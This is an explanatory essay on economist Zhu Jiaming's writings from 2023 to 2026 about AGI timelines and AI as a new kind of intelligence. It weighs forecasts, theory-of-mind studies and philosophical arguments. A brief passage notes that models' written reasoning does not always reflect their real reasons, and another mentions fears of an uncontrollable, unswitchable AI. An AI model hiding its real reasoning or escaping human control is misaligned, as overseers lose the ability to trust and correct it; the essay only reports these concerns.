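# Zhu Jiaming on the arrival of AGI and AI as a new kind of intelligence

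## Who Zhu Jiaming is and where these views are stated

Zhu Jiaming (朱嘉明) is a Chinese economist who has written and spoken about artificial intelligence (AI) since early 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. He has a doctorate in economics, has worked at the United Nations Industrial Development Organization, and has taught at the University of Vienna and National Taiwan University. He now chairs the academic and technical committee of a digital finance institute in Hengqin, a district of Zhuhai next to Macau.

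Most of his books are about growth and money. Xia Bin and Xie Longfei, reporters for the state-run China News Service who interviewed Zhu in March 2023, list among them *Unbalanced Growth* and *From Freedom to Monopoly*, a history of two thousand years of the Chinese monetary economy. He later wrote a book on blockchain and digital currency, and another on the metaverse. AI is the latest in a series of digital technologies that Zhu has taken up as an economist. In his writing on AI, he draws on its history and philosophy and on what engineers and forecasters have published, and does not report experiments or AI systems of his own.

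### The texts from 2023 to 2026

The earliest text is Zhu's preface, from the start of 2023, to a Chinese book called *AIGC: The Age of Intelligent Creation* (AIGC stands for "AI-generated content"). As Xia and Xie quote it, he called the coming change a shift in the paradigm of civilization comparable to the Neolithic, when people took up farming and settled in villages. The comparison ranks AI above the printing press, the steam engine and electricity. The reporters don't include his reasoning.

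Within months, Zhu also used smaller comparisons. When Xia and Xie asked about Bill Gates's opinion that ChatGPT would matter as much as the personal computer and the internet, Zhu found it largely reasonable. In June 2023 he called large AI models a watershed in human civilization since the Industrial Revolution. The three comparisons span thousands of years, so they can't all be measured estimates. They do show that Zhu thought in terms of whole epochs from the beginning, which is unusual for an economist asked about a new product.

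The China News Service interview is an abridged transcript of seven questions and answers for general readers. In it, Zhu gave his early view that talk of AI as a threat was premature, but three of the questions were about China's place in technology, and he answered those as an adviser on industrial policy. He said that China was still well behind the West in AI and could not close the gap at a steady pace. He proposed promoting applications first, so that demand from them would develop the underlying industries, and said investors would have to wait three to five years or longer for a return. He also wanted scientists' education to be shorter because their most inventive years are few, and he observed that hardly any of OpenAI's founding team had gone through the full sequence from bachelor's degree to postdoctoral post.

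The other three texts are footnoted essays of fourteen to eighteen pages in *Twenty-First Century* (二十一世紀), a bimonthly journal of the Chinese University of Hong Kong. Zhu wrote the first, *人工智能大模型* ("Large AI Models"), for the June 2023 issue, as a survey for readers who had just discovered ChatGPT. He explains what a large model is, how AI research led to it, how the software is designed, and what chips and electricity it needs. He then discusses the effect on human knowledge and ends by asking whether people will sooner or later become the tools of the models.

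A year later, Zhu (2024) published a more philosophical essay, *科學的科學* ("The Science of Sciences"). He argues that AI began by borrowing from logic, linguistics, psychology and neurobiology and has come to change each of them, so that AI is turning into a science on which other sciences rest. He also claims that AI has the potential to be a knowing subject, something that itself knows and thinks.

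The most recent essay, *AI歷史的重要里程碑* ("Important Milestones in the History of AI") (Zhu, 2026), looks back ninety years to the Turing machine and seventy to the Dartmouth conference. The Turing machine is an imaginary device that the British mathematician Alan Turing described in 1936. It reads an endless paper tape one square at a time. A fixed set of rules determines, from the symbol on the square and the machine's current state, what it writes, which way it moves and which state it enters next. Turing showed that a single "universal" machine could do the work of any other if the universal machine's tape began with a description of the other machine. Modern computers run different programs on the same hardware by the same principle.

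The Dartmouth conference was an eight-week summer meeting in New Hampshire in 1956. Its organizers introduced the term "artificial intelligence" and proposed to work from the conjecture that every feature of intelligence can in principle be described so precisely that a machine can simulate it. Most of the 2026 essay is a history of these two events and of the later slumps in AI research. In the third part, Zhu turns to the future and gives his fullest statement on when machines will reach and pass human ability.

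All three essays synthesize other people's work, and their technical details need checking. In the 2023 essay, Zhu expands MaaS, a layer of the AI industry, as "Mobility as a Service", a transport planning term, instead of "model as a service". He dates BERT, an early Google language model, to October 2018 in one essay and to 2019 in the next; the earlier date is right. The sources are also uneven, ranging from original papers by Turing and others to posts on Chinese social media. The 2024 essay relies on one such post for the logician Kurt Gödel's views on minds and machines.

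Small errors like these do little damage to an argument about the nature of thought, but they matter more in forecasts. The 2023 essay repeats, without testing it, an estimate that AI would use 15 percent of the world's electricity by 2025. It cites secondary sources, a social media account and a newspaper's web column. In 2025, all the world's data centers together used a small fraction of that amount for all purposes, including AI.

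### Large models, AGI, superintelligence and the singularity

A large model (大模型) is a neural network with very many parameters, trained on huge amounts of data. A neural network is a program made of layers of simple units, loosely patterned on nerve cells. The parameters are numbers, most of which set how strongly one unit affects another. To train a language model, engineers have it predict the next word in a passage, compare the prediction with the real word, and adjust the parameters slightly to reduce the error. They repeat this over an enormous body of text, without writing in any rules of grammar. They then train the model further on smaller sets of examples and on people's ratings of its answers.

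Zhu's own 2023 definition starts with a minimum size of 100 million parameters, a threshold he says keeps rising. GPT-3, the 2020 OpenAI model he treats as the turning point, had about 175 billion. He gives the English equivalent as "foundation model", a term that emphasizes use over size. It refers to a model trained once on general data, on which others build many applications.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches or exceeds human ability across almost all intellectual tasks. A program that only plays chess is not AGI, however well it plays. Some definitions are stricter than others. In an IBM explainer, *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?*, Bergmann and Downie (2024) require human-level ability across "any task", which is stricter than "almost all". They note that researchers have not agreed on exactly what would qualify. Two people can therefore agree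 about what the machines can do and still give different dates for AGI.

Superintelligence (超級智能, or in Zhu's earlier writing 超級人工智能) is AI far more capable than humans in almost every field. Yang Qingfeng, a philosopher at Fudan University in Shanghai, disputes many writers' picture of it as the top of a ladder that begins with narrow AI, made for one kind of task, and passes through AGI. Yang (2025) objects in *人工智能连续论反思与存在论探析* that the ladder treats AI as one tool that gets steadily better. Yang compares AI's actual development to a rock that has cracked but not yet split, and places one of the cracks at the point where AI stops being a tool and becomes an agent that acts for itself.

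Zhu has changed his position on whether AI can be divided into distinct stages. In June 2023 he wrote that large models had erased the boundaries between "weak", "strong" and "super" AI, and that the classification had lost its meaning. A year later he treated super AI as distinct and wrote about its coming maturity, and by 2026 he again described AGI and superintelligence as successive stages. The later usage makes a forecast possible, because predicting when a stage will arrive requires a boundary that marks its start.

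The technological singularity (技術奇點) is the supposed point at which self-improving AI makes technical progress too fast for humans to control or foresee. Zhu credits the idea to the mathematician John von Neumann and says the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge popularized it. Once an AI system is better than people at designing AI systems, it can design a better successor, which can then do the same. Zhu describes the result as runaway exponential growth and an irreversible change in human civilization.

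"Exponential" is a loose word here, because exponential growth alone doesn't produce a singularity. A quantity that doubles every two years can keep doing so without ever reaching a breaking point. A true singularity requires the doublings to come faster and faster, which depends on how strongly each improvement in AI speeds up the next. In the 2026 essay, Zhu reports the disagreement on this without settling it. He says that the inventor Ray Kurzweil expects a gradual climb, while Vinge expects a rapid explosion once self-improvement begins. He also mentions a third opinion, that superhuman ability will spread unevenly from field to field, much as electricity did.

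### The Chinese term for AGI

The Chinese term 通用人工智能 literally means "general-use artificial intelligence". It can refer to either AGI or "general-purpose AI", a system that is useful for many jobs but does not match a human mind. The difference matters to anyone who collects forecasts, because general-purpose AI has existed since the first large language models.

Translators at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research center at Georgetown University in Washington, met the problem in Yuan's *Song-Chun Zhu* (2025), a Chinese news interview that they put into English. They chose "general purpose AI". Their footnote explains that Chinese writers who use the term usually mean broadly capable AI, and that "AGI" would suggest a machine resembling human cognition. (Zhu Jiaming is not Song-Chun Zhu, or 朱松纯, the AI scientist at Peking University whom Yuan interviewed.)

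The interview itself fits the CSET footnote badly, because Song-Chun Zhu's conditions for 通用人工智能 go well beyond broad usefulness. As Yuan reports, he sets three: it can complete an unlimited range of tasks, it notices by itself what needs doing, and its own values drive its decisions. In its brochure *迈向通用人工智能* (2026) ("Towards AGI"), the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, which he directs, also gives "Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)" as the name that scholars abroad use for 通用人工智能. The CSET footnote is a fair warning about common usage, but the term's meaning depends on the writer.

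Zhu Jiaming's 2026 essay makes clear that he means the stronger sense of the term. He adds "artificial general intelligence, AGI" in English where the term first appears, and mostly writes "AGI" after that. He also places AGI directly before superintelligence and the singularity, where the weaker sense would not fit.

The term does not appear in the interview or in the essays of 2023 and 2024. In those years Zhu wrote about large models, machine intelligence in general, and occasionally super AI. The closest he came was "general large model" (通用大模型) in June 2023, but there he was discussing how well a model performs in situations not covered by its training.

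## When Zhu expects AGI

In May 2023, Zhu told a technology conference in Guangzhou that a fourth wave of AI would come within three years, when industry would put AI into practice and everyone's way of life would change. This forecast was about the use of AI, not the arrival of AGI. *Influence of AI technology on finance industry to be examined* (Nina and Jasmine, 2023) reports that he also said large language models had sped up the development of AGI. The report is in English, and 通用人工智能, the Chinese term for AGI, has two senses, so he may only have meant AI with more uses.

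Zhu was more guarded in the essay he published the next month. He wrote that a truly general large model was still a long way off and that models could not keep growing forever, partly for physical reasons. For decades the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, but quantum effects now make it hard to shrink them much further, and power use and memory also set limits. Zhu lists some ways around these limits, such as combining several small chips or moving to quantum computers.

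He also expected that, past some point, each increase in size would improve a model less. He doesn't estimate where that point is. Elsewhere in the essay, he quotes an observation that new skills appear only after a model's size has grown exponentially past a threshold. If each new skill took a model ten times larger, three more skills would take one a thousand times larger, and the cost would soon stop anyone from continuing.

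In June 2024, Zhu took the coming of super AI for granted but gave no year.

By June 2026, Zhu no longer considered AGI a long way off. He opens his essay of that month by saying that AGI "is widely predicted" to arrive within the next few years, and later calls the singularity a future now within reach. The journal's editors also wrote in the same issue that AGI seemed close.

Zhu describes a change that bears on the limits of 2023, though he doesn't return to those limits himself. In 2025, he writes, developers stopped relying only on more parameters. With DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released openly that January, and OpenAI's o3 series, they used reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to train models to "think" through a problem before answering. If models can improve this way, progress can continue even when making them bigger no longer helps. The physical limits remain,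 because longer reasoning also uses chips and electricity.

### Zhu's own date and the dates he reports

Most of the dates in the 2026 essay belong to other people.

| Forecaster | What is to come | When |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | AGI | 2026 |
| Elon Musk | AI beyond the intelligence of all humans combined | 2030 |
| Surveyed experts | AGI | 2040 to 2050 |
| Surveyed experts | Superintelligence | Within 20 to 30 years of AGI |
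| Ray Kurzweil | The singularity | 2045 |
| Zhu Jiaming | The singularity | Perhaps no more than 110 years after 1936, so by 2046 |

Only the forecast in the last row is Zhu's own, and he hedges it with "perhaps". He counts from Turing's 1936 paper but doesn't show how he reached the total. Kurzweil's date of 2045 is 109 years after 1936, so Zhu probably rounded that figure up. If so, his forecast depends on Kurzweil's "law of accelerating returns", the idea that progress is exponential because each breakthrough supplies better tools for the next. Zhu reports this reasoning but doesn't test it.

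The survey figures point to a date later than 2046. If AGI arrives between 2040 and 2050 and superintelligence takes another two to three decades, superintelligence arrives between 2060 and 2080. Zhu writes that it may follow *within* two or three decades, however, so the survey doesn't strictly rule out 2046. For that date to hold, AGI would have to come near the start of the experts' range, and superintelligence would have to follow in about six years.

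After giving the survey's dates and Musk's, Zhu adds that current technical progress seems to support "these predictions". It can't support both, because progress fast enough for AGI in 2026 would refute a forecast of the 2040s. His evidence, that the best systems approach or exceed elite human performance in programming, writing and mathematical reasoning, clearly favors the earlier dates.

### The 9,800 predictions

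Zhu attributes the survey figure to a large survey of AI researchers, which he says analyzed 9,800 predictions and found that half the experts expected AGI between 2040 and 2050. His footnote leads to an earlier edition of Dilmegani's *AGI/Singularity*, a web page that the research firm AIMultiple updates. The page compiles predictions from several sources, not from a single survey. In the November 2026 edition, which counts 10,000 predictions, Dilmegani combines 11 surveys of more than 6,000 people with 3,900 predictions from online forecasting sites and the views of some well-known researchers and entrepreneurs.

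The range of 2040 to 2050 comes from just one of the surveys, in which the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked experts about probabilities in 2012 and 2013. As Dilmegani summarizes the answers, the experts thought AGI more likely than not to emerge by then, which doesn't mean that half of them expected it in the 2040s. They gave it a 90 percent chance by 2075. They also gave superintelligence a 10 percent chance of emerging within two years of AGI and a 75 percent chance within about thirty years.

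Zhu introduces the survey figure as part of a "sharp compression" of AGI timelines, but the figure predates ChatGPT by about ten years. Dilmegani's page has better evidence for Zhu's point. The research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers nearly identical questions in 2022 and 2023. In 2022 the researchers gave even odds of "high-level machine intelligence" by 2059. About a year later they gave even odds by 2047, twelve years sooner.

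Pooling old and new forecasts hides this kind of movement. Live Science's *AGI could now arrive as early as 2026* describes an earlier edition of the analysis, which covered about 8,600 predictions made between 2009 and 2023, many by forecasters who had not yet seen a computer write a passable essay.

### Dating AGI without a boundary

The forecasters were also answering different questions. In a 2019 survey on Dilmegani's list, half the respondents expected machines to beat the typical human worker at over 90 percent of economically relevant tasks before 2060. In a 2018 survey, the threshold was 99 percent of the tasks people are paid to do, and half the respondents expected machines to reach it before 2068. In August 2026, users of the forecasting site Metaculus expected a "weakly general" AI in 2028 and a general one in 2033. Dilmegani also treats "singularity" as another name for AGI,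 while Zhu expects the singularity to come after AGI.

All this lends some support to Zhu's June 2023 claim that the boundaries between weak, strong and super AI had disappeared. Zhu gave three reasons in a single sentence: large models showed emergence (abilities that appear suddenly as models grow), could be scaled up, and combined many functions. He didn't develop the argument, but he may have meant that a large model could outdo most people at one task and fail at something a child could do, so it didn't belong to any one stage.

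Forecasters can still put a date on AGI despite its blurred boundary, but they must first choose a test for it. Adam Khoja and Laura Hiscott, whose work Dilmegani describes, use a scale of ten mental abilities on which 100 percent counts as AGI. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27 percent and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57 percent. Such a scale has no stages on the way to AGI, much as Zhu claimed in 2023, but it still defines when AGI has arrived.

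If AGI requires human-level performance at *almost all* intellectual tasks, it arrives only when AI gains the last important ability it lacks. Khoja and Hiscott thought this would be continual learning, the ability to keep new knowledge from one session to the next, and that it would take at least one breakthrough.

Yang would date AGI by a different kind of event. He describes a change from tool to agent, and also a philosophical rupture, when a superintelligent agent becomes a subject with knowledge of its own. Neither is defined by a test score, so a system could do very well on Khoja and Hiscott's scale without either having happened.

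Zhu doesn't choose among these approaches. In 2026 he treats AGI as a stage with a date, but he doesn't withdraw his claim that the stages have dissolved. He also names no test for AGI, so nobody could say in 2030 whether it had come "within the next few years".

### The warning from the AI winters

Zhu gives a reason for caution in the same essay, where he describes the two "AI winters", periods when funding for AI and interest in it fell sharply. He dates the first from 1974 to 1980. In a 1969 book, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert had proved that a single-layer neural network could not solve some simple problems, such as telling whether exactly one of two inputs is on. They noted that more layers might help. Many readers missed this and took the book as a refutation of neural networks in general, and research on them almost stopped.

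A few years later, the mathematician James Lighthill reviewed AI for Britain's Science Research Council. He judged that the attempt to build a general intelligent machine had basically failed and that its supporters had not kept most of their promises. The council heavily cut its funding for AI, and the loss of confidence spread to the United States.

The second winter, from 1987 to 1993, followed a boom in expert systems, programs that applied knowledge from human specialists in fields such as medical diagnosis. These systems were expensive to maintain and failed on any case outside their narrow subject. Zhu concludes that promising too much and failing to deliver destroys trust. He says this still applies to the discussion of AGI, where breakthroughs need solid research rather than empty publicity.

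Two pages later Zhu quotes Musk's dates, the boldest in the essay, without applying that lesson to them. He might also have mentioned a forecast by Herbert Simon, whose theorem-proving program he praises as the most important result of the Dartmouth conference. Dilmegani recalls that Simon predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, a deadline that passed in 1985, between the two AI winters.

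The AI winters are a reason to discount confident claims, but they don't show that AI is about to stall again. The two AI Impacts surveys suggest that researchers have lately underestimated the pace of progress, since they moved their predicted dates earlier.

### Forecasts in late 2026

Less than a month remains before Musk's deadline for AGI. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, also named 2026. According to Dilmegani, Altman expected OpenAI to have an internal system by the end of the year that he would call AGI, meaning one that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, but he conceded that the company was "not quite yet" there. In January, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind gave roughly even odds of AGI by 2030, and by October he expected it in 2028 or 2029.

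A larger panel of experts expects AGI later. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 205 AI experts when half of its panel would agree that AGI exists, assuming it does occur. Their median answer was 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. Zhu wrote that AGI was "widely predicted" within a few years. Company heads did predict this, and forecasts on some forecasting sites were fairly close, but this panel's were not.

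It is hard to say whom to believe. Company heads see unreleased systems, but they also gain from excitement about AGI. The panel's date may be later partly because its question sets a stricter standard. Experts may still disagree about whether a machine qualifies long after it has become very capable.

Explaining his caution in January, Hassabis said that progress was fast in fields such as coding and mathematics, where answers can be checked, but that coming up with new questions and theories was harder. Two of Zhu's three examples, programming and mathematical reasoning, come from these fields. Zhu was right about both, and the systems of late 2026 are stronger still. But his definition of AGI covers much more, and he offers no evidence about the rest.

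### Song-Chun Zhu's objection

Song-Chun Zhu, the head of the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, thinks companies are taking the wrong approach to AGI. In remarks to the state broadcaster CGTN, which appear in Geopolitechs' *What is AGI*, he says most people in companies who talk about AGI have not studied it deeply. He calls them entrepreneurs who use the term to raise funds and attract attention.

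He doesn't discuss language models there, but the companies that talk most about AGI build them, and his conditions for AGI explain why he would not expect a language model to qualify. Zhu requires an AGI to notice by itself what needs doing and to act on its own values. A model that only answers prompts does neither, however good its answers are. The objection is weaker against newer agents built on language models, which take some steps unprompted, though it is harder to say whether they have values of their own.

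Many researchers share part of his doubt. In a 2025 survey for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence that Dilmegani cites, 76 percent of the 475 respondents, most of them academics, thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. Zhu Jiaming had made a similar point about model size in 2023. But people who doubt that larger models are enough can still expect AGI to develop from them with some further invention, as Khoja and Hiscott do.

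Song-Chun Zhu's alternative is a simulated child called Tong Tong. He says in Geopolitechs that she began in a small room with a few toys on a table and learned to pick them up, move them and stack them. His team then gave her a larger room to walk and dance in, an apartment with parents and grandparents, a younger brother, a kindergarten and finally a town, where she has to find out from other people what a task requires. He calls Tong Tong the first AGI agent, so in his sense of the term AGI has already arrived. But a system that can do household chores in a simulated apartment is far from matching people at almost all intellectual tasks.

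## In what sense AI is a new kind of intelligence

Zhu's forecasts concern when machines will match people. On what sort of thing such a machine would be, he has given three different descriptions.

In June 2023, Zhu wrote that large models give AI an ability to think that is close to human thinking yet very different from it. He called such a model a new carrier (新載體) of high intelligence. A year later he wrote that AI had the potential to be a knowing subject (認識主體). He also credited it with a form of life that could escape the limits of biochemistry and evolve faster. In June 2026 he was more careful, writing that computationalism, the doctrine that thinking is a form of computation, implies that thought could run on a silicon medium (矽基介質). He added that the doctrine had widened people's understanding of intelligence, whether or not it was entirely right.

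The 2024 wording is the strongest of these claims, because only it describes AI as something that could know for itself. A library carries knowledge without knowing anything, and a sum is the same whether it is done on paper or on a chip. None of the three essays goes as far as calling AI "silicon-based life", Yang's phrase for the machines of science fiction.

### Perkins's three dimensions

Zhu's argument for the new carrier starts from the Harvard psychologist David Perkins, who in 1995 divided intelligence into three dimensions. Neural intelligence belongs to the nervous system, experiential intelligence is knowledge built up in particular fields, and reflective intelligence is the ability to monitor and direct one's own thinking. Zhu asserts that large models have all three, without going through them one by one, and concludes that the models are highly intelligent.

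Experiential intelligence fits large models best, since their training text covers nearly every field. Reflective intelligence fits in part, because a model can break a problem into steps and correct itself on the way. Neural intelligence fits badly. Zhu describes it as "use it or lose it", but a large model's parameters normally stay fixed once training ends, so a model that nobody has run for a year works as well as before.

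Even if AI fully had all three dimensions, that would not show *high* intelligence, because people of modest intelligence have them too. Showing high intelligence requires a measurement, and Zhu offers one from a test of social understanding.

### GPT-4 and the theory-of-mind tests

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what others believe, want and intend. Zhu reports that experts at Johns Hopkins University found that GPT-4 scored 100 percent on some tests where people score about 87 percent. His footnote cites a WeChat news item with a headline about GPT-4's mind crushing humanity's. The underlying study is *Boosting Theory-of-Mind Performance in Large Language Models via Prompting* (Rahimi Moghaddam and Honey, 2023).

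They adapted 16 short stories from brain-imaging research. In one, Sarah leaves her shoes under her dress and goes shopping, and her sister borrows them and puts them under the bed. The question is whether Sarah assumes the shoes are still under the dress. Each model answered every question 20 times, for 320 answers. People had 18 seconds to read a story and then answered yes or no on a new screen.

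GPT-4 scored nearly 80 percent without help, below the human score, and 100 percent when the prompt included two worked examples and an instruction to think step by step. Zhu mentions the step-by-step reasoning but leaves out the lower score. The human score is also a poor measure of social understanding. The same people scored 86 percent on control stories about things like maps and photographs, so many of their mistakes probably came from lapses of attention or memory.

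Rahimi Moghaddam and Honey wrote that their data could not show whether the models have a "mental faculty" for understanding minds. Worked examples that had nothing to do with anyone's beliefs also raised the scores, so the prompts may simply have led the models to reason more carefully.

GPT models did less well on other early tests. In *ToMBench* (2024), a broader set of tasks, the best GPT-4 version scored 75.3 percent, compared with 85.4 percent for people, and step-by-step prompting almost never helped. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes two more tests. For a study by Michal Kosinski, an assistant wrote 40 new stories that no model could have memorized, and GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-old children do. Tomer Ullman altered a classic story about a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate" by making the bag transparent, so the person who finds it can see the popcorn.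 GPT-3.5 passed the original test and failed the altered one.

De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, found that newer models were nearly perfect on the classic tests and much less affected than older ones by changes in wording. Yet every model they tried scored zero on one new variant. In it, Adu leaves a flower on a chest, and Lin moves it to a suitcase while Adu is at school. Anthropic's model Claude took this for a "classic false belief task" and answered that Adu would look on the chest. A person who pictures the room would presumably realize that Adu will see the flower on entering.

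Games test the same ability without stories. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had models and people play an employee who decides each round whether to work or shirk. Their opponent was a program that adapted to the player. GPT-5 earned about as much as the people did, and it did better than they did in a version of rock-paper-scissors with opponents of varying sophistication. Sohail and colleagues caution that identical choices need not come from the same mental process.

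*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment with two small language models. The experimenters could read what a character believed and what was true separately from a model's internal activity. When they altered that activity, the model's answers changed, so it was using the information.

This later evidence supports Zhu's view better than the score he cited. Models have caught up with people on many of these tests, but they can still fail because of a detail that most people would notice. That is roughly what one would expect of thinking that is close to ours yet very different. However, the models in these studies date from 2025 or earlier, and the newest ones may no longer have this weakness.

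### Computationalism and the Church–Turing thesis

In 2024, Zhu moved from test scores to theory. His argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Intelligence is behavior that people can define and measure.
2. A machine can compute whatever people can define and measure in this way.
3. By the Church–Turing thesis, a Turing machine can do any calculation that a person can do by following an algorithm.
4. Human intelligence and the powers of a Turing machine are therefore equivalent.

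The second premise is false as stated. A question can have an exact yes-or-no answer in every case even if no algorithm can find all the answers. Zhu's 2026 essay includes an example, the halting problem.

The conclusion also goes further than the thesis. Turing modeled a person who calculates with pencil and paper, has a finite number of states of mind and follows fixed rules. The thesis is about calculation of this sort, so it can't prove computationalism's claim that getting a joke or choosing a career is such a calculation. In 2026 Zhu states the thesis correctly and more narrowly, as the claim that a Turing machine can compute every intuitively computable function. He adds that nobody can strictly prove even this, because "intuitively computable" has no formal definition.

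A better argument for thought on a silicon medium, which Zhu doesn't use, comes from a thought experiment by the philosopher David Chalmers. Lin Zuoquan (2025), a Peking University professor, recounts it in the popular essay *人工意识* ("Artificial Consciousness"). Surgeons replace a person's nerve cells one at a time with silicon parts that do the same job. If the experience of red depended on living cells, it would fade during the replacement, yet the person would behave as before and notice nothing. That seems absurd, which suggests that experience depends on how the parts are organized rather than what they are made of. The argument assumes that a silicon part could do everything a nerve cell does. It also concerns a faithful copy of a brain, which a large language model is not.

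If these arguments succeed, they weaken the claim that AI is a new kind of intelligence. A machine equivalent to a human mind would be the same kind of intelligence in another material, perhaps faster and with more memory. Zhu needs a separate argument that AI differs in kind.

### Wittgenstein's lion

Zhu compares computers to the lion in Ludwig Wittgenstein's remark that if a lion could talk, we would not understand it. He explains that a language serves the form of life in which it arises, and a lion's form of life is wholly unlike ours. In his view, computers have also created their own form of life and language, and can still equal human intelligence. Zhu attributes to Wittgenstein the comment that Turing's 1936 paper was only about humans calculating. He considers this an underestimate, but it describes Turing's model rather well.

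But people do understand chatbots. A language model learned to talk from human writing about human needs and habits, whereas a lion's speech would come from a lion's life. Zhu could answer that fluent language hides a difference, as the flower story suggests. His argument would then rest on the models' odd mistakes, and the comparison with the lion would add little to it.

Zhu's wording also shifts. In the passage on the lion, he writes 生命形式, a form of life in the sense of a way of living. A page later, he writes that AI's 生命形態 can escape biochemistry and evolve faster, which sounds like a claim about a type of living thing. He gives no argument for moving from a way of living to a type of living thing. AI models do change much faster than species, but mainly because companies build new ones.

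Zhu also looks for a difference in logic between AI and human intelligence, but he misapplies a source. John von Neumann observed that the retina processes what the eye sees in only three successive steps, and inferred that the nervous system uses a logic unlike that of mathematics textbooks. Zhu summarizes this as a conjecture about the logic of AI, with the retina as an example, but von Neumann was writing about the human brain. If artificial neural networks also depart from textbook logic, they resemble the brain in that respect, so this isn't the difference Zhu is looking for.

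### Searle's room and Gödel's doubt

There are two well-known objections to the idea that a machine can know things. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a rule book in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. The man matches the symbols against the rules and passes back symbols that make good answers. The people outside think he understands Chinese, but he doesn't, and Searle argued that a computer running a program doesn't understand either.

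Zhu finds this easy to refute, because the man's ignorance doesn't show that the whole running system lacks understanding. He also quotes the view that even the simplest program has some primitive meaning, since it makes things happen as well as shuffling symbols. Searle had already answered the first point in his article. If the man memorizes the rules and works outdoors, he is the whole system, and he still understands no Chinese. Defenders of the system reply that the man's own ignorance still doesn't show that the system lacks understanding. At most, Zhu's reply shows that Searle failed to prove that machines cannot understand. Zhu would need a different kind of evidence to claim that they do.

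The other objection rests on the logician Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem of 1931, which shows that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic cannot prove some true statements. Some people infer that the human mind must exceed any machine because it can see that these statements are true. Zhu rightly notes that the theorem sets no limit to human reason. To see that such a statement is true, a person must know that the system is consistent, and people can be wrong about that.

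Gödel's own doubt went beyond the theorem. By Zhu's account, Gödel thought the brain very probably works like a digital computer but denied that mind and brain are the same. He held that the brain has too few nerve cells for everything the mind does. Zhu asks whether large models now unite mind, brain and computer, and writes that if they do, Gödel's denial no longer holds. The argument depends on that condition. A model that writes a good proof shows that a machine can produce the proof, but not how a human mathematician found one.

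### AI's own language and psychology

Zhu also sees a growing imbalance between natural language and AI's own language. A large language model converts words into long lists of numbers, transforms these through many layers, and turns the result back into words. Users see only the words that go in and come out. As a result, Zhu writes, AI's language may be able to accommodate natural language, but the reverse is impossible. He then writes that AI can read natural language, while humans "need not" understand the machine's.

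"Impossible" is too strong, because people invented the binary code that computers run on, as Zhu says, and the experiment on characters' beliefs shows that researchers can read some of what happens between a model's input and output. "Need not" is true of someone who wants a recipe, but not of someone who has to decide whether to trust a model. Newer models write out their reasoning in ordinary language, but this helps only partly because, as de Haan and colleagues note, it doesn't always include the model's real reasons. There is an imbalance, but research can reduce it.

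He also predicts that as super AI matures, AI will inevitably form its own psychological system, which would exist alongside a human psychology partly shaped by AI. He reasons that mental life is the working of a nervous system, that all mental phenomena, including emotions, are information, and that all information can be modeled.

Searle also had an answer to this, which was that a simulated rainstorm leaves nobody wet, but a simulated addition does produce a real sum. The dispute is over whether emotion is more like rain or like addition, and calling emotion information doesn't settle it. Zhu's example is a companion robot that calculates an emotional state from a person's mood, its own internal readings and its surroundings, then adjusts its face, gestures and speech to match. Engineers designed that system to suit people, so it is weak evidence that AI will develop a psychology of its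 own.

### The halting problem

In 2026, Zhu also names the halting problem as something no AI will solve. The problem asks for one method that can tell, for any program and any input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. If such a method existed, a programmer could write a program that applies it to the program's own code and stops only if the prediction is that it will run forever. The method would be wrong about that program, so it can't exist. Zhu concludes that even AGI will face problems beyond its ability, and he calls the halting problem the fundamental boundary of intelligence.

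If thinking is computation, the boundary applies to people as well and gives them no advantage over AGI. If people could cross it, human thought would be more than computation, and the equivalence that Zhu claimed in 2024 would fail. His wording fits the first option, since he writes of "intelligence" in general. The proof rules out only a method that works for every program, and programmers can often work out whether a particular program will stop. AGI doesn't need such a method to match people, because they don't have one either.

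Andrew Yao, a computer scientist and winner of the Turing Award, described the same limit at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026. According to *中國學者姚期智* (Hong Kong China News Agency, 2026), he said that AI is still fundamentally a Turing machine, however much data it has, and cannot solve the halting problem. He also expects quantum AI to make notable progress within five to ten years. Quantum AI would have the same limit, because a quantum computer can do some calculations faster but can't solve the halting problem either.

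### From tool to knowing subject

Zhu argues that AI is a potential knowing subject mostly by listing functions in which he says it has made breakthroughs, from perception, memory and reasoning to emotion and even consciousness. He sees in these breakthroughs the potential to know and to surpass humans.

Consciousness is the most doubtful item on the list. Lin agrees that machine intelligence is real and may differ from the human kind, but concludes that today's AI is not conscious. He leaves open whether a machine could have its own kind of consciousness, which would function like ours but lack human subjective experience. In *Where are the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence?*, the computer scientist Guojie Li (2026) wants people to stop talking about "machine values" and about giving machines consciousness. Li thinks the danger is an *unconscious* intelligence that keeps changing the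 world and that nobody can switch off.

Yang also thinks that AI could become a knowing subject, though through breaks rather than accumulation. The break between tool and agent begins when a machine deals with the real world. He cites a Google DeepMind robot model that can work out which object could be used as a makeshift hammer, and he sees a limited degree of subjecthood in this ability.

Yang also disputes that AI has achieved memory, as Zhu claims. Humans draw on memory as a source of knowledge, but in his view AI has only stored and encoded information, not real memory. AI's experience so far comes from human data. Machines could gain knowledge that doesn't depend on a human body if they learned from their surroundings, including from contact with other species. By this standard, a chatbot could pass every theory-of-mind test and still have only secondhand experience.

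## What a stronger intelligence would mean for humanity

In the first half of 2023, Zhu gave two very different accounts of what powerful AI would mean for people. In March he told Xia and Xie that humans and AI were in a friendly competition that was not driving humanity into a dead end. He called talk of a threat premature and said the urgent task was to understand the technology and use it. He also expected AI to make people think harder, because once a machine can do what they do, they have to ask what else they can do. In his view, they make progress as soon as they ask.

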